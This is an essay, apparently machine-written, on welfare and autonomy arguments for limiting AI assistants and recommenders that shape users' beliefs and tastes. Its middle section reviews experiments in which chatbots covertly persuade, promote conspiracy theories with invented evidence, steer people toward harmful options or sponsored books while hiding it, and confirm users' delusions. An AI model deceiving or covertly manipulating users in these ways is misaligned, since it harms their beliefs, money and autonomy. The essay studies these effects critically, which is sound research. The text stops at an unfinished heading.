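# Autonomy and welfare as reasons to limit AI systems that shape users' beliefs and preferences

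## Two reasons for regulating how preferences are formed

Recommender systems choose and order the songs, videos, posts or products a person sees. AI assistants answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks. Both serve what people already want, but they can also change it. After a year with a music service or a chatbot, a person may like and believe different things. Some lawyers, philosophers and policymakers would limit these systems for that reason, by law or through companies' rules for their own products.

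The proposals rest on two main justifications. The welfare-based justification is that a system makes its users' lives go worse. The autonomy-based justification is that it interferes with users' ability to form and govern their own beliefs and preferences, even if things turn out well. Often both apply. A betting app that hooks a nineteen-year-old harms him and also bypasses his judgment, so a legislator who wants to restrict it need not decide which justification matters more. The choice matters when a person's tastes change without her noticing and she is then better off by her own standard. Economists and legal scholars debated a version of this problem for laws and markets long before recommender systems were common, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

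### Beliefs, preferences and tastes

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the last bus leaves at eleven, and a timetable may prove her wrong. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, such as taking the bus over driving. She may have reasons for it (the bus is cheaper, parking is a nuisance), and she may change her mind if those reasons turn out to be bad. A taste is a preference for certain experiences or goods that need not rest on a reason. A man who likes coffee better than tea is not mistaken about anything. When a system changes a belief, one can at least ask whether the new belief is true. A change in taste cannot be checked this way, which is a large part of why tastes are the harder case.

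*Reconciling normative and behavioural economics* (Lecouteux, 2021) takes four meanings of "preference" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, and three of them are relevant here. "Anna prefers coffee" can mean that she enjoys it more. Bob likes the taste of sugar in his coffee but thinks it unhealthy, so he prefers coffee without sugar in the sense that he judges it better for him. When a waiter asks Carla whether she prefers coffee or tea, the waiter only wants to know which to bring, so her preference is what she would choose. A recommender's engineers are roughly in the waiter's position. They have a record of what people picked and how long they stayed with it. If Bob takes sugar, they cannot tell from that record alone whether he has stopped worrying about his health, enjoys sugar too much to resist it, or took it because the bowl was on the table.

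Preference formation is the process by which a person comes to have a preference, as distinct from satisfying it. For example, a girl who dislikes olives at first but comes to love them over summers of eating them at her grandmother's table has formed a preference, which she satisfies when she later buys a jar.

An endogenous preference depends on the rule, product or influence being evaluated, so it cannot serve as an independent standard for that evaluation. Suppose a town has never run a decent bus service and its residents, who all own cars, say they would rather drive. A council that cites this as its reason for not running buses is arguing in a circle, because the lack of buses helped to produce the preference. In a starker example, Lecouteux describes a 2007 experiment in which Badger and colleagues asked long-time heroin addicts what they would pay for an extra dose of buprenorphine,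 a heroin substitute. The subjects offered much more when they were waiting for their regular dose than when they had just had it, even if the extra dose would not come for another five days. It is hard to say which of the two prices they "really" wanted to pay. The experiment had only thirteen subjects, so it works better as an illustration than as a measurement.

AI systems can affect preferences and beliefs in several ways. A recommender selects perhaps thirty songs out of millions to show someone, and she is unlikely to come to love songs she never hears. An assistant also frames what it describes, since "a challenging album" and "an album many listeners find tiring" can refer to the same record. It can argue for an opinion or a purchase and answer objections as they come up. The method most specific to software is adaptation to feedback. If a listener finishes one track and skips another,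 the program raises its estimate that she will finish tracks like the first and offers more of them. She gets used to them and finishes more, and the new data then confirm the estimate, which is now partly an estimate of the program's own effects. Each step follows from something she did, but she never chose the direction. A designer could not avoid the problem by presenting everything neutrally. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argued in 2003 that there is no neutral way to present a choice. A playlist, for example, has to start with some song. Some ways of ordering a playlist can still be worse than others.

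### Sunstein's case for interfering with preferences

Sunstein had taken up the broader question years earlier in two articles about law, "Legal Interference with Private Preferences" (1986) and "Preferences and Politics" (1991). He argued against the view that government should take people's existing preferences as given and satisfy as many of them as it can. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a commentary on his theory, describes this view as an economic conception of government, in which public action is justifiable when it repairs a market failure and welfare means getting what one is willing to pay for. Sunstein wanted to put democratic deliberation at the center instead, because he thought it serves both individual autonomy and a richer idea of welfare.

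Sunstein's argument starts from the endogeneity of preferences, meaning that they depend partly on existing conditions, including the law. People tend to demand more money to give up a thing they own than they would pay to acquire it, which is known as the endowment effect. The law determines who owns what at the outset. If a legal rule has already helped to fix how much people value a thing, officials cannot use that value to justify the rule. Sunstein also draws on the philosopher Jon Elster's reading of the fable of the fox and the grapes. Because the fox cannot reach the grapes, he decides that he does not want them, and it would be odd to cite that decision as a reason to keep them out of reach.

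One objection, based on liberty, is that adults are entitled to want what they want, and officials who try to correct their wants treat them like children. This objection does not have to assume that people know what is good for them. Lecouteux separates two reasons for thinking that satisfying preferences matters. The welfarist reason is that choices reveal what makes the chooser better off. The other, which he calls contractarian and associates with the economist Robert Sugden, is that people should be free to choose, whatever their ends and however inconsistent their choices. Sugden judges an arrangement by the range of opportunities it gives people to satisfy any preference they might turn out to have. Evidence that preferences change with people's surroundings does little to weaken this position, which doesn't assume that preferences are stable. Sugden makes an exception for people who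 acknowledge that they have lost control, such as heroin addicts, but he thinks genuine cases are rare.

The other objection is that such regulation is futile, because law is poorly suited to changing what people want, and those who keep their old preferences will find other ways to satisfy them. The evidence that preferences are endogenous weakens the general form of this objection, since if existing rules already shape preferences, rules have some power over them. The objection is stronger as a warning that a legislature may not be able to change preferences in the way it intends, even if its rules affect them. It has less force against limits on AI systems, though, because many such limits would stop a company from giving users a particular taste rather than try to give them one.

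Sunstein answers the objection from liberty by arguing that interference can make preferences more autonomous. On his account, people are autonomous when they reach decisions with "full and vivid awareness of available opportunities", with the relevant information, and without illegitimate or excessive constraints on how their preferences form. Philosophers dispute whether that is the right account of autonomy, but if something like it is correct, leaving people alone does not always respect their freedom. A worker who has never heard of a hazard does not exercise much autonomy in preferring the more dangerous job, and a law that makes the employer tell him about it takes away nothing he would want to keep. Sunstein presents the idea as part of the liberal tradition. In passages that Lecouteux reproduces, he cites John Stuart Mill's complaint that Jeremy Bentham's ethics made no attempt to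 help people form their own character.

"Preferences and Politics" names three kinds of case in which a democracy may override private preferences.

- Collective judgments and aspirations. People may vote for serious public broadcasting while spending their own evenings on situation comedies. Sunstein does not think the viewing figures show what they really want and the votes do not. As citizens they may be acting on a considered view of what kind of culture they would like to have, and law can give effect to it.
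- Preferences that have adapted to unjust conditions or to a lack of opportunities. Sunstein reads Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* as a study of this: women brought up to expect little learned to want little, and their contentment was then available as an argument for the way they had been brought up.
- Conflicts between a person's present and later interests, which he calls intrapersonal collective action problems. Addiction is the plainest example. Each cigarette may be worth smoking at the time, but it makes going without the next one harder, and the smoker ends up in a position she would not have chosen at the start. Sunstein extends the point to some habits and to plain short-sightedness.

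He worried that if officials may set aside what a woman says she wants because she would want something else in better conditions, they can make her do a great many things and call it her freedom. The old phrase for this danger, "forced to be free", comes from Rousseau. Limiting interference to a few kinds of case only partly contains the danger, because somebody still has to judge when opportunities are too few or background conditions unjust, and past circumstances have shaped that person's preferences too. The same worry applies to AI, since a regulator who requires a recommender to cultivate better taste is shaping users' preferences as surely as the company was.

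### How welfare and autonomy come apart

Sunstein's appeals to welfare and to autonomy are separate arguments, though they are easy to read as one because he often makes both for the same law and his examples tend to involve both. The case against addiction is mainly about welfare. The smoker's later life goes worse, and it would do so even if she had fully understood the consequences when she started. The case about adapted preferences can rest on autonomy alone. A woman who never saw an alternative to the role she was raised for may be contented in it, and her life may be going well by the standard she now has. Someone who objects to how she came by that standard therefore needs a reason other than unhappiness.

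Lecouteux distinguishes welfare from autonomy by the stage at which each is determined. A person's level of welfare, he proposes, depends on the stage of preference satisfaction, when she chooses and gets what she chose. Her degree of autonomy depends on how much control she had over the earlier stage of preference formation. In his example, Octavia keeps strictly to a healthy diet because she cares about her fitness, so a policymaker concerned with her diet would find nothing to fix. But if she cares so much about fitness because she lives in a society that despises fat people, and fat women especially, it is much less clear that the preference is her own. Lecouteux would settle the matter by asking whether she would accept the influence if she knew about it. A person can also autonomously form a preference that is bad for him. A man who has read widely about climbing without ropes, and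 has watched friends die doing it, may take it up as autonomously as anyone chooses anything, even though it may be very bad for him.

Lecouteux does not treat autonomy and welfare as wholly independent. He holds that satisfying a preference is a sound standard for policy only if the person formed the preference autonomously. If he is right, autonomy can support limits on AI systems in two ways. It may be a condition for treating people's satisfaction as evidence that they are doing well, so that a defect in how a preference arose weakens the evidence. Or it may be valuable in itself, so that the defect counts against the influence even when the person is undoubtedly doing well. Anyone who argues for limits on the basis of autonomy needs to specify which of these they mean, because only the second still applies when the influence indisputably improves welfare.

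### A satisfied user

To test whether autonomy is a reason for regulation on its own, we need a case in which welfare gives no grounds for complaint. Suppose Mara lets an AI assistant choose her music. In January she listens mostly to demanding jazz, which rewards attention and is hard to play while doing anything else. The assistant begins to mix in smoother tracks. She skips those less often, so it gradually plays more of them. By December she listens almost entirely to background music that costs the company less to supply. She has not noticed any change. She enjoys her listening more than she did in January, and would say so after careful reflection.

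None of the three kinds of case in "Preferences and Politics" fits Mara well. She could search the whole catalogue all year, so it would be a stretch to say that she adapted to a lack of opportunities. Her satisfaction has gone up, unlike the addict's. She might once have aspired to be a person who listens to difficult music, which would be a higher-order preference (a preference about which preferences to have), but on reflection she now approves of the tastes she has ended up with.

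Sunstein's definition of autonomy applies more clearly to Mara's case. She could have looked for other music, but she probably wasn't vividly aware of it while the assistant was choosing what she heard. The definition does not settle whether the drift was also an illegitimate constraint on how her preference formed, because the two sides would disagree about what counts as "illegitimate". A defender of the assistant can point out that a friend with a large record collection might have had the same effect on her, and few people would want to regulate a friend's influence.

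The welfare reason also faces a difficulty. Mara judges her year by a taste that the assistant gave her, so her approval is endogenous in the same way as the car owners' preference for driving. The January Mara might have been dismayed, but that does not show that the December Mara is wrong about how much she enjoys herself, and most people would hesitate to tell her that she is.

How one reacts to the case probably depends on details that the story fixes in one way and could have fixed in another:

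- The company could have told her. A message in March saying that her selection was moving toward easier music would have given her the chance to object, and if she had then let it continue, the complaint that the change happened behind her back would mostly disappear.
- She could have asked for it. If Mara had said in January that she wanted something she could work to, the assistant would have been carrying out her own plan, even if she later forgot that she had made it.
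- Someone else could profit. As things stand the company saves money on every track. Had the background music cost exactly as much as the jazz, her enjoyment would be the same, and so would her lack of awareness, but the suspicion that the company was using her would have less to rest on.
- The assistant could have changed a belief instead of a taste. Suppose it had led her to think that her favorite saxophonist had stopped recording, when he had not. Her evenings might be just as pleasant, but she would now be wrong about something, and she could find out.
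- The change could be harder or easier to undo. If a fortnight with her old records would bring the taste back, Mara has lost very little that she could not recover. If she has lost the ability to hear what she used to hear in them, then trying both kinds of music again would no longer tell her which she would have preferred had the assistant left her alone.

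## What experiments show about AI systems and users' beliefs and tastes

Researchers have to test three claims in Mara's story separately: her assistant changed what she likes, the change lasted, and she approves of it on reflection. Experiments show clearly that AI systems can change people's beliefs and choices. There is less evidence that the changes last, and few researchers have checked whether people object once they know about the influence. Beliefs are the best studied because a researcher can ask for someone's opinion before and after a conversation, while a taste may take months to form.

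### Changing beliefs

Researchers usually pay people to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a position, then compare their opinions with those of people who talked about something else. They assign the conversations at random, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the chatbot. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes what is probably the largest such study. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models, and attitudes moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Models that put more facts into their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to the person made little difference.

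Studies like this measure what happens after someone agrees to argue about politics with an AI, which most people rarely do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measures persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. Registered voters from three US states spent four weeks using a chatbot built by the researchers for everyday tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, participants in one of these groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

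Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers followed a bell curve, the open conversation would move someone from the middle to about the 64th percentile, and the hidden persuasion would move them to about the 51st. The smaller effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, and estimated that the open conversation shifted it by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 point.

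One reason for the gap is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations and never mentioned it to 40 percent of the group, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page partway through to create more openings. But rarity does not explain the whole gap. Adjusting for the people who had never received the arguments only doubled the estimate, to 0.068. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks may also persuade less. The sentences about basic income had a median length of 54 words in total in a hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

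This is good evidence about one kind of influence, a covert instruction to push a political opinion. The researchers tested only one issue, on which few people hold firm views, and used a deliberately restrained chatbot. A company might get a larger effect by training a model specifically to persuade or by having it draw on slanted sources. But the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to push the opinion than ordinary use would.

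People might also be harder to talk into a falsehood than out of one, in which case persuasive chatbots would do more good than harm. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested this. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

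| Model and instructions | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

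On average, then, refuting the theories was not reliably more effective than promoting them. But instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to promote the theories by roughly two-thirds and barely changed its power to refute them. In about 15 percent of the conversations where the model was told to promote a theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory after setting out the facts. It kept some of its power to promote the theories because a speaker can mislead by choosing true statements carefully and leaving out the context. A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

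In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the model that promoted a conspiracy theory higher than the model that refuted one, both for new information and for the quality of its arguments. Users' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether a system is informing them. Instructing a system to be accurate does not depend on those impressions, but there is no equivalent instruction for tastes.

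A smaller experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants discussed the options with a neutral assistant that tried to help them, and others with a manipulative one that secretly tried to steer them toward a harmful option. In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in 42 percent of cases with the manipulative assistant and 13 percent with the neutral one. In the financial problems, the figure for the manipulative assistant was about 61 or 62 percent. For the neutral assistant, the paper gives 36 percent in its abstract and 28 percent in its results, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large either way. Giving the manipulative assistant a set of psychological tactics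 made it little more effective. Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. But participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly, and people may defer more readily to an assistant when the money is imaginary.

A writing assistant can change opinions without offering any argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and the opinions they expressed in the post and in a survey afterward shifted toward that side. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues confirmed the effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. Their 2024 paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, was published in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *Biased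 AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, about the same as the open conversation produced in the basic-income experiment. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warnings made little difference.

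*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with an opinionated assistant search their own memories less for something to say and focus on judging and elaborating on the assistant's suggestions. This changes how beliefs form, so it could matter to someone concerned with autonomy even when the suggested opinion is sound.

### Changing choices and tastes

The basic-income chatbot could try to persuade users only when basic income came up in conversation. People open a recommender or a shopping assistant to be shown things, so these systems don't have that limit. The small effect of hidden political persuasion is therefore weak evidence that hidden commercial persuasion would also fail.

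Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to receive from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants. Among those who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 percent picked a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8 percent, with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, it rose to 61.2 percent. The share did not differ significantly among the five language models they tried.

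Only 22 percent of the people in the persuasion group said they had noticed any bias. In another group, where the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing, 41 percent chose a sponsored book and 15 percent noticed bias. A further group got a warning in advance and saw the word "Sponsored" next to the promoted books, but 55.5 percent still chose one, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The labels may have had little effect because they did not correct how the chatbots described the other books. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but in an analysis of the conversations, the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly.

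This experiment comes closest to Mara's situation. Most participants did not know that anyone was steering them, and they seemed no less satisfied with what they got. The researchers offered everyone a dollar in exchange for the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, depending on the group, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had produced real conviction, but that reading may be too generous. About two-thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so many of them cannot have cared much which book they had chosen, and no one had read the book yet. The researchers also picked the sponsored titles at random, so there was no reason to expect them to suit the reader better than the alternatives.

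It is also doubtful that anyone's taste changed. In terms of the coffee examples, the experiment measured what Carla tells the waiter, and a person can order something different today while liking exactly what she liked yesterday. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a formula that separates the two. Let *u* be a user's present preferences, *c* her situation and *x* a product. The probability that she ends up with *x* is a sum over the preferences *u′* that she might come to have:

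P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | u′, c) · P(u′ | u, c)

The first factor on the right is the chance that someone with preferences *u′* ends up with the product, and the second is the chance that this user comes to have those preferences. A company can sell more of *x* by raising the first factor, for instance by having the assistant mention *x* more often. It shapes preferences when it changes the second. The book experiment shows that chatbots can raise the total, but not that they do so through the second factor. Showing that would require following the same people over time.

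Qiu and Mei distinguish four kinds of commercial influence: mentioning a product, framing information, steering people's next steps, and shaping preferences over the long term. They write that direct evidence that companies already use AI systems to shape long-term preferences "remains limited". As of May 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google labeled the advertisements in their AI products and said they kept them separate from the answers, and Anthropic said that Claude would carry none. Commercial preference shaping may still be more common than this evidence suggests. Researchers could easily miss it, because its effects would build up over many conversations and leave no single advertisement to point to, and company documentation does not independently verify how the products behave.

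Companies that run recommenders keep very detailed records, but mostly of users' behavior. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) draws on a field experiment in which Netflix withheld improvements to its recommender from a control group and recorded what every user in the experiment was shown and played. An experiment like this can show that a recommender changes what people watch, but people with the same tastes may watch different things only because their home pages offer different titles. To find out whether tastes had changed, Netflix would have to show both groups the same titles afterward and see whether they still chose differently.

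The best evidence of a change in what people want comes from companion-style chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 people in total. In the larger one, 2,028 UK adults talked with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more relationship-seeking for some participants, and colder and more formal for others. They tracked how much people liked the conversations separately from how much they wanted to keep having them.

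At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they got used to the cold ones. To measure attachment, the researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness rose over the month in every group, and faster with the warm versions. People who had used the warm versions were also more inclined to seek out AI companionship. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

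These effects are a few points each, and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Still, Kirk and colleagues measured wanting repeatedly in the same people, which is not possible in a one-off shopping task. Mara enjoys her music more than she used to, whereas these users came to want more of something they were enjoying less. A critic can therefore make a complaint about their welfare that does not apply to Mara.

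*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalization changes how a language model affects its users. On five consecutive days, 992 people asked a model for relationship advice. Some used a model that remembered earlier sessions, others used one that had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, and the rest used one that had no information about them. Personalization made some difference to how people sought advice and what they disclosed. But several changes, including how close people felt to the model and how useful they thought it was, came mainly from repeated use. Every group used a chatbot, so the study had no comparison with people who went without one.

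### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments ended within an hour of the conversation, and the few that went on longer had mixed results. Before the main part of their experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed in one group to present social media favorably. Attitudes in that group moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60 percent of the original effect.

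By contrast, the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income did not build up over time. None of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect. Among participants who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimate was 0.099, roughly three times the figure for the whole group. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as cause and effect, because participants' own behavior determined who fell into that subgroup. Still, one would expect this pattern if each remark had a small effect that soon wore off.

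A change in belief that is easy to reverse may still last if nobody corrects it. In the first conspiracy experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims as soon as participants had recorded their new opinions. Belief in the conspiracy then dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. This suggests that corrections can work when they come immediately and address the same claims. A user misled at home usually gets no such correction, and the experiment does not show what she would believe a month later.

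A recommender can make the effect of an intervention last even when users themselves have not lastingly changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran for a socially useful purpose. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from that behavior and kept recommending differently after the campaign ended. Engagement stayed higher. The authors attribute much of this to the algorithm's learning and present evidence against the simpler explanation that the campaign had persuaded people.

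The same question arises about Mara. By December she may have come to prefer background music, or the recommender may simply keep playing it to her. Her listening records for the year would look much the same in either case. Resetting the recommender and seeing what she went back to would show which had happened. If her old taste returned within two weeks, most of the change was in the software. None of the experiments described here includes that test, and the longest, on basic income, ran for about three months.

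### What happens in ordinary use

In experiments, researchers decide what the chatbot will try to do, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what happens when nobody has told the assistant to influence anyone. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.

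They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her, without her realizing it, into putting economic needs above the environment. Or it could write a public comment for her that does not reflect her position. By "values" they mean guiding principles that hold across many situations, not shallow preferences. A drift from jazz to background music would probably not count, so their figures provide little evidence about tastes.

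A transcript seldom shows what someone's real values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. In severe cases, an assistant confirms a delusion, or a user leaves moral judgments or personal decisions entirely to the assistant. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, the researchers note, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in those about software.

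Some conversations showed signs that the potential had been realized. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had written for them. Several of these people came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs continued to believe them.

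The authors then examined a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which a user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, but this is partly because the classifier often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. The other two results are more informative. People tend to approve of an assistant that agrees with them, even when it is misleading them, which is a problem for any company that trains its models on users' ratings.

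These rates are approximate. The classifier usually came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never mentioned it to Claude. They think actual harm is probably more common than they measured. The study also had no comparison group, and some of the people whose suspicions Claude confirmed would have found confirmation somewhere else.

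### Whether users object

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed how 1,500 people in 75 countries had answered an earlier survey, which asked them to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. More people rejected influencing users, a category that also covered bias, than any other trait. About 18 percent opposed it, and only 12 people asked for it. Some respondents wanted the AI to leave decisions to the user, and others worried about the politics or commercial interests of its developers.

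The answers of the other 82 percent do not amount to consent, since nobody asked them about influence specifically. The respondents were English-speaking online workers, and two people who sorted the same answers into categories agreed only moderately. About 12 percent of respondents wanted the AI to adapt to the situation or to themselves, and some of those wanted it to learn from them. This is a difficulty because Mara's taste drifted as a result of her assistant learning from her.

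People's behavior when they suspect influence is a better test than their survey answers. In the basic-income experiment, the group that got the hidden arguments was slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend. These differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and used it as much during the study.

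The book experiment was the only one in which participants learned exactly how a chatbot had influenced their choice and could then choose again. After explaining the purpose of the study and naming the sponsored books, Salvi and colleagues again offered participants a dollar in place of their book. In the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. In the search group it hardly changed. Some people evidently valued a book less once they knew how they had come to choose it, but the large majority of those who had kept theirs kept it again. They may still have objected to the chatbot steering them, since a choice between a book and a dollar could show only whether they wanted the book.

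## Welfare-based reasons for limiting preference-shaping assistants

Anyone who wants to limit AI assistants on welfare grounds has to defend three claims:

1. The shaping leaves users worse off than they would otherwise be.
2. Neither the users nor competition between companies will put this right.
3. A limit would do more good than harm, once its costs and side effects are counted.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. An assistant may harm people who would soon have stopped using it anyway, and a rule against a real harm may be worse than the harm itself.

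The claim about harm compares Mara's welfare with what it would have been if she had used a different assistant. She enjoys her music more in December than she did in January, but an assistant that led her to better jazz might have made her happier still. To keep the case hard, assume that no other assistant she could realistically have used would have pleased her more. Whether she has lost anything then depends on what welfare is.

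### Four theories of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is whatever makes a person's life go well for her. According to *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in recognizing three kinds of theory: hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Some desire theories count the preferences people actually have, while others count the ones they would have if they knew more.

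Hedonism identifies welfare with a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. Mara's evenings are more pleasant than they were, so on this theory she is better off, however she came to enjoy them. Many people find hedonism too narrow. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) gives the example of a professional tennis player who gets little fun from tennis but wants to find out how good she can become. If Mara used to listen to jazz for a similar reason, she has lost something that hedonism leaves out.

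On the actual-preference theory, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she in fact prefers. In both January and December, Mara was getting her first choice. Let u₁ and u₂ be numerical scales that represent her preferences in the two months:

u₁(jazz) > u₁ and u₂ > u₂(jazz)

To show that the change made her better off, one would have to show that u₂ is greater than u₁(jazz), but these numbers are on different scales. Her preferences determine only the order of the options within each scale. She is doing well by her present ranking and badly by her old one.

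*Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism* (Qizilbash, 2020) traces the informed-preference theory to John Stuart Mill and the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi's "true" preferences are those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. This standard probably does not count against Mara's new taste, because she could learn everything about the assistant and the catalogue and still have the same taste.

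Mill's standard is easier to meet. He held that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, and Mara has experienced both. But he wrote in *Utilitarianism* that people can lose their intellectual tastes for lack of time or opportunity, and then turn to lesser pleasures because they can no longer enjoy any others. If that happened to Mara, she is no longer a competent judge of jazz.

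An objective list names several goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, love and friendship, some of which benefit a person whether or not she wants them. Mara's loss is most plausible on this theory. If the list includes appreciating difficult art, she has less of that than in January, and someone has to weigh the loss against her extra pleasure. But another list-maker might decide that music she can work to leaves her more time for her friends. Sunstein objects to such theories because what is good for one person may not be good for another. A regulator who used a list to restrict Mara's assistant would be telling her that jazz is better for her than the music she prefers, and many reasonable people would disagree.

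### Harms that most theories count

The welfare argument is stronger when an assistant deprives people of something that matters on nearly any theory of welfare. Suppose a man asks an assistant for a phone plan and it steers him to one with charges he overlooks. He then has less money for pleasure, for whatever he prefers, and for most things on an objective list of goods. Deception usually does the same kind of harm, since people who act on false beliefs tend to fail to achieve their aims.

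Compulsive use is nearly as clear a case of harm. Someone who stays up until 3 a.m. talking to a companion chatbot she no longer much enjoys loses pleasure and sleep, and would probably choose differently if she were thinking clearly. The actual-preference theory is the only one on which this is hard to count as a harm, because at each moment she may be doing what she most wants.

An assistant can also exploit common errors of judgment. People give too much weight to the present, are too optimistic, and overlook costs that sellers hide. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, calls the results "behavioral market failures" and argues that they can justify government action even when a choice harms only the person who made it.

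In all these cases, the assistant leads people away from their own goals. Sunstein calls a measure that helps people reach their own goals "means paternalism", and compares it to a GPS device, which gives directions to a destination the driver picked. "Ends paternalism" replaces people's goals with different ones. A rule that makes a shopping assistant state the full cost of a phone plan does not change the customer's goals, so someone can defend it without settling which theory of welfare is right.

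### When the preference is the product

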